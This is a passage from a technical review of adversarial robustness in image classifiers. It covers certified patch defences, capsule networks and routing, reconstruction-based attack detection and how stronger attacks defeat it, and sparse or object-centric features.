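| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

A patch covering 3% of the image made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet images. Each of that network's final features depends on a region 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, so a patch anywhere can influence nearly all of them. Against patches covering 2% of the image, the two earlier defences certified 7.1% and 14.0% of ImageNet images.

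Much of PatchGuard's lead comes from training. While training BagNet, Xiang and colleagues hid the strongest block of evidence for the right class, which made the network spread its evidence over more windows. Without this step, certified accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches was only 13.3%. The small windows also lower clean accuracy, which is about 55% for PatchGuard and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) avoided that drawback by covering regions of the image instead of restricting the network's windows. It blanks out a square of the image, classifies the rest, and repeats this for a set of squares chosen so that at least one completely hides any permitted patch. It then checks a label by blanking out a second square as well. If an image gets the right label with every possible pair of squares blanked out, no patch can change the result. The right label always passes the check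 because, once the first square hides the patch, blanking out a second never changes the answer, while a wrong label always fails because some second square hides the patch and restores the right label. With a vision transformer, the method reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against 2% patches.

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier, including a flat one without parts. BagNet's windows aren't parts in the usual sense either. Brendel and Bethge found that the windows with the most evidence for "tench", a large fish, often showed human fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to alter most of the image, and the pieces of the image don't need to correspond to meaningful parts.

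### Why the guarantee fails for a faint perturbation

Under the usual ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel a little, so the perturbation reaches all 676 windows. The voting rule would then require a lead of more than 1,352 votes, but there are only 676. It therefore can't certify any image, even one on which every window agrees.

A perturbation over the whole image also needs a smaller change in each window than a patch does. Suppose the wrong label would win if its average score rose by 0.1. A whole-image perturbation has to raise the score in a typical window by only 0.1, while a patch that reaches 36 of the 676 windows has to raise each of their scores by about 1.9. Clipping and masking remove changes that large, but a faint perturbation over the whole image leaves no unusual block to find.

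Voting could still help if most windows resisted the perturbation. If the leading class is 200 votes ahead, an attacker has to change more than 100 votes, or about 15% of the windows, and can choose the easiest ones. To rule this out, a designer would have to certify individual windows against faint perturbations, which is the original problem again, but with only 17 by 17 pixels per window. Error-correcting codes and lists of attributes have the same problem.

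Compositional networks have the same limitation. Their outlier model can set aside ten bad cells among a hundred good ones, but if every cell is slightly wrong, it has no intact majority to rely on. Cosgrove and colleagues tested only patches, so the large gains on PASCAL3D+ don't show whether the networks resist perturbations spread across the whole image with a budget such as 8/255.

### Capsules and routing by agreement

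Capsule networks are designed to check the parts against one another, which might help against an attack that reaches all of them. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) group neurons into capsules, each of which represents an object or a part of one. A capsule outputs a vector whose length is the probability that the object or part is present, and whose direction describes its pose and other properties.

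Each part capsule i predicts the pose of every larger object j by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix:

ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

A wheel in a certain place and at a certain angle, for example, implies a car in a certain place and at a certain angle. The object's capsule adds up these votes with weights cᵢⱼ, then squashes the total s so that its length stays below one:

sⱼ = Σ over i of cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ

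vⱼ = [ ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) ] · sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖

Routing then shifts each part's weight toward objects whose vector vⱼ agrees with the part's vote, and the network repeats the calculation a few times.

Suppose a wheel and a door vote on two possible objects, a car and a boat, and each starts with a weight of 0.5 on each object. Both vote (0, 2) for the car, so the weighted total is (0, 2), which squashing shortens to a length of 0.8. Their votes for the boat are (0, 2) and (0, −2), which cancel out. The dot product of each car vote with the car's vector is 0.8 · 2 = 1.6, so the vote's weight rises to e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1), or 0.83. The car's length then increases to 0.92, while the boat's stays at zero.

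If this worked as intended, an attacker would have to make the parts of another object appear and agree on its pose. *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton and Frosst, 2018) replaced the vector with a matrix for the pose and a separate number for the part's presence. This network withstood some attacks better than a convolutional one.

### Re-tests of capsule networks

Stronger attacks soon weakened the claim. *CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) misled capsule networks on German road signs with a black-box attack designed to be imperceptible. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) trained capsule and convolutional networks to nearly equal clean accuracy on four datasets and measured how large a perturbation each attack needed to succeed. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation, first for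 the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, chosen wrong label | Boundary attack, no gradients | DeepFool, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 |
| Clothing | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 |
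| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 |

On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four datasets, the capsule network was easier to fool than the convolutional network with every attack in the table. Under DeepFool it looks more robust on the other three, but the attack seems to have worked badly there. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it should need a smaller perturbation than an attack that has to produce a particular one. It always needed a smaller one on the convolutional networks, but it needed a larger one on the capsule networks for digits, clothing and house numbers.

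Michels and colleagues also looked for single perturbations that would each fool a network on many images. Those designed on capsule networks had to be larger than those designed on convolutional networks, and on SVHN they were more than three times larger. However, the smaller perturbations also fooled capsule networks, so an attacker could use those instead.

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) found a likely reason for the early results. Routing repeats several steps of weighting and squashing, and they suspected that this spoils the gradient used by the attack. Their attack skips routing, averages the votes with equal weights, and uses the gradient of that average to perturb the pixels. They then test the perturbed image on the complete network. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about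 8/255). Both networks use the same ResNet-18 layers.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack on the output | Attack on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 0.0% | |
| Capsule network | 92.8% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 79.5% | 43.9% | |
| Capsule network, adversarially trained | 75.0% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Capsule network, trained against both attacks | 76.4% | 49.6% | 44.1% |

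The ordinary capsule network lost most of its apparent robustness, and Gu, Wu and Tresp expected better attacks to remove more of it. With adversarial training, the two designs were level in robust accuracy, but the capsule network had lower clean accuracy. On SVHN, even the best capsule network had slightly lower robust accuracy, at 34.9% against 36.1%.

Routing may not even assemble parts into objects. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) trained networks on upright digits and tested them on rotated, stretched and shifted ones, which capsules should handle well. The original capsule network scored 79%, compared with 66% for the convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues had used as a baseline. Removing the routing raised the capsule network's score to about 82%. A plain convolutional network that averaged its features over the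 whole image scored 94% with fewer than half as many weights. Despite its title, the paper draws no conclusion about adversarial attacks.

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) measured the routing directly. In the middle layers of a network with 16 capsules per layer, an active capsule sent its output to fewer than two possible targets on average, almost regardless of the image. A network that builds a new tree of parts for each image would use many more targets.

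In *RobCaps*, however, Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) found capsule networks more robust than convolutional networks with a similar number of weights. They too concluded that routing contributed little, and attributed the benefit to the features the capsules learn.

### Redrawing the image as a check

A capsule network can also check for attacks by reconstructing its input. During training, a small additional network learns to reconstruct the image from the vector of the correct class. At test time, it uses the vector of the predicted class instead. If an attacker has caused a shoe to be classified as a shirt, the reconstruction should look like a shirt, and a large difference from the input reveals the attack. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) proposed this check and also showed that an attacker who takes the reconstruction into account can get past it.

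*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold so that the check wrongly flags 5% of normal images. On handwritten digits, PGD changed the capsule network's label on 99% of images, and the check caught all of them. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label on every image and escaped detection on 19%. A convolutional network with the same kind of check let 28% through. An attack designed to fool the check as well succeeded less often, and many of the perturbed digits had started to look like the wrong class to a person. Qin and colleagues took this as a sign that capsules rely on features closer to those people use.

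The check often failed to detect attacks on pictures of clothing. Gu, Wu and Tresp combined their attack on the votes with the attack on the check. The combined attack changed the label on 95.6% of images and escaped detection on 86.1%. The corresponding attack on the convolutional network with the same check escaped detection on 81.2%, so the capsules gave no advantage. The two attacks differ in detail, but each was the strongest PGD attack that Gu, Wu and Tresp reported for its network.

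### Sparse features and object-centric models

Newer methods for splitting an image into meaningful pieces have had little testing of this kind. Object-centric models, for example, represent a scene as separate objects. In 2025 Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues argued that modern segmentation networks already separate objects well, and that classifying an object without its surroundings reduces mistakes caused by misleading backgrounds. But resistance to misleading backgrounds is a poor predictor of robustness under attack. Sitawarin and colleagues' part-based classifiers also had this resistance, yet without adversarial training they failed completely under AutoAttack.

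A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity of a network layer as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Qi Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers using such features were more robust to random noise in the images and to wrong labels in the training data. Random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation chosen to fool the classifier. In the same year, Aaron Li and colleagues attacked sparse autoencoders attached to language models and found that small changes to a text could alter which features were active while hardly affecting the model's output.

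Stevinson and colleagues argue that overlap between features lets an attacker add up many small changes. If so, features with less overlap should be harder to attack, which is a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* found that reducing overlap made small artificial networks more robust. In ResNet-18, it showed only the reverse effect, that adversarial training reduces overlap. A direct test would reduce overlap in a full-sized image classifier without adversarial training, then run PGD through the whole system at 8/255.
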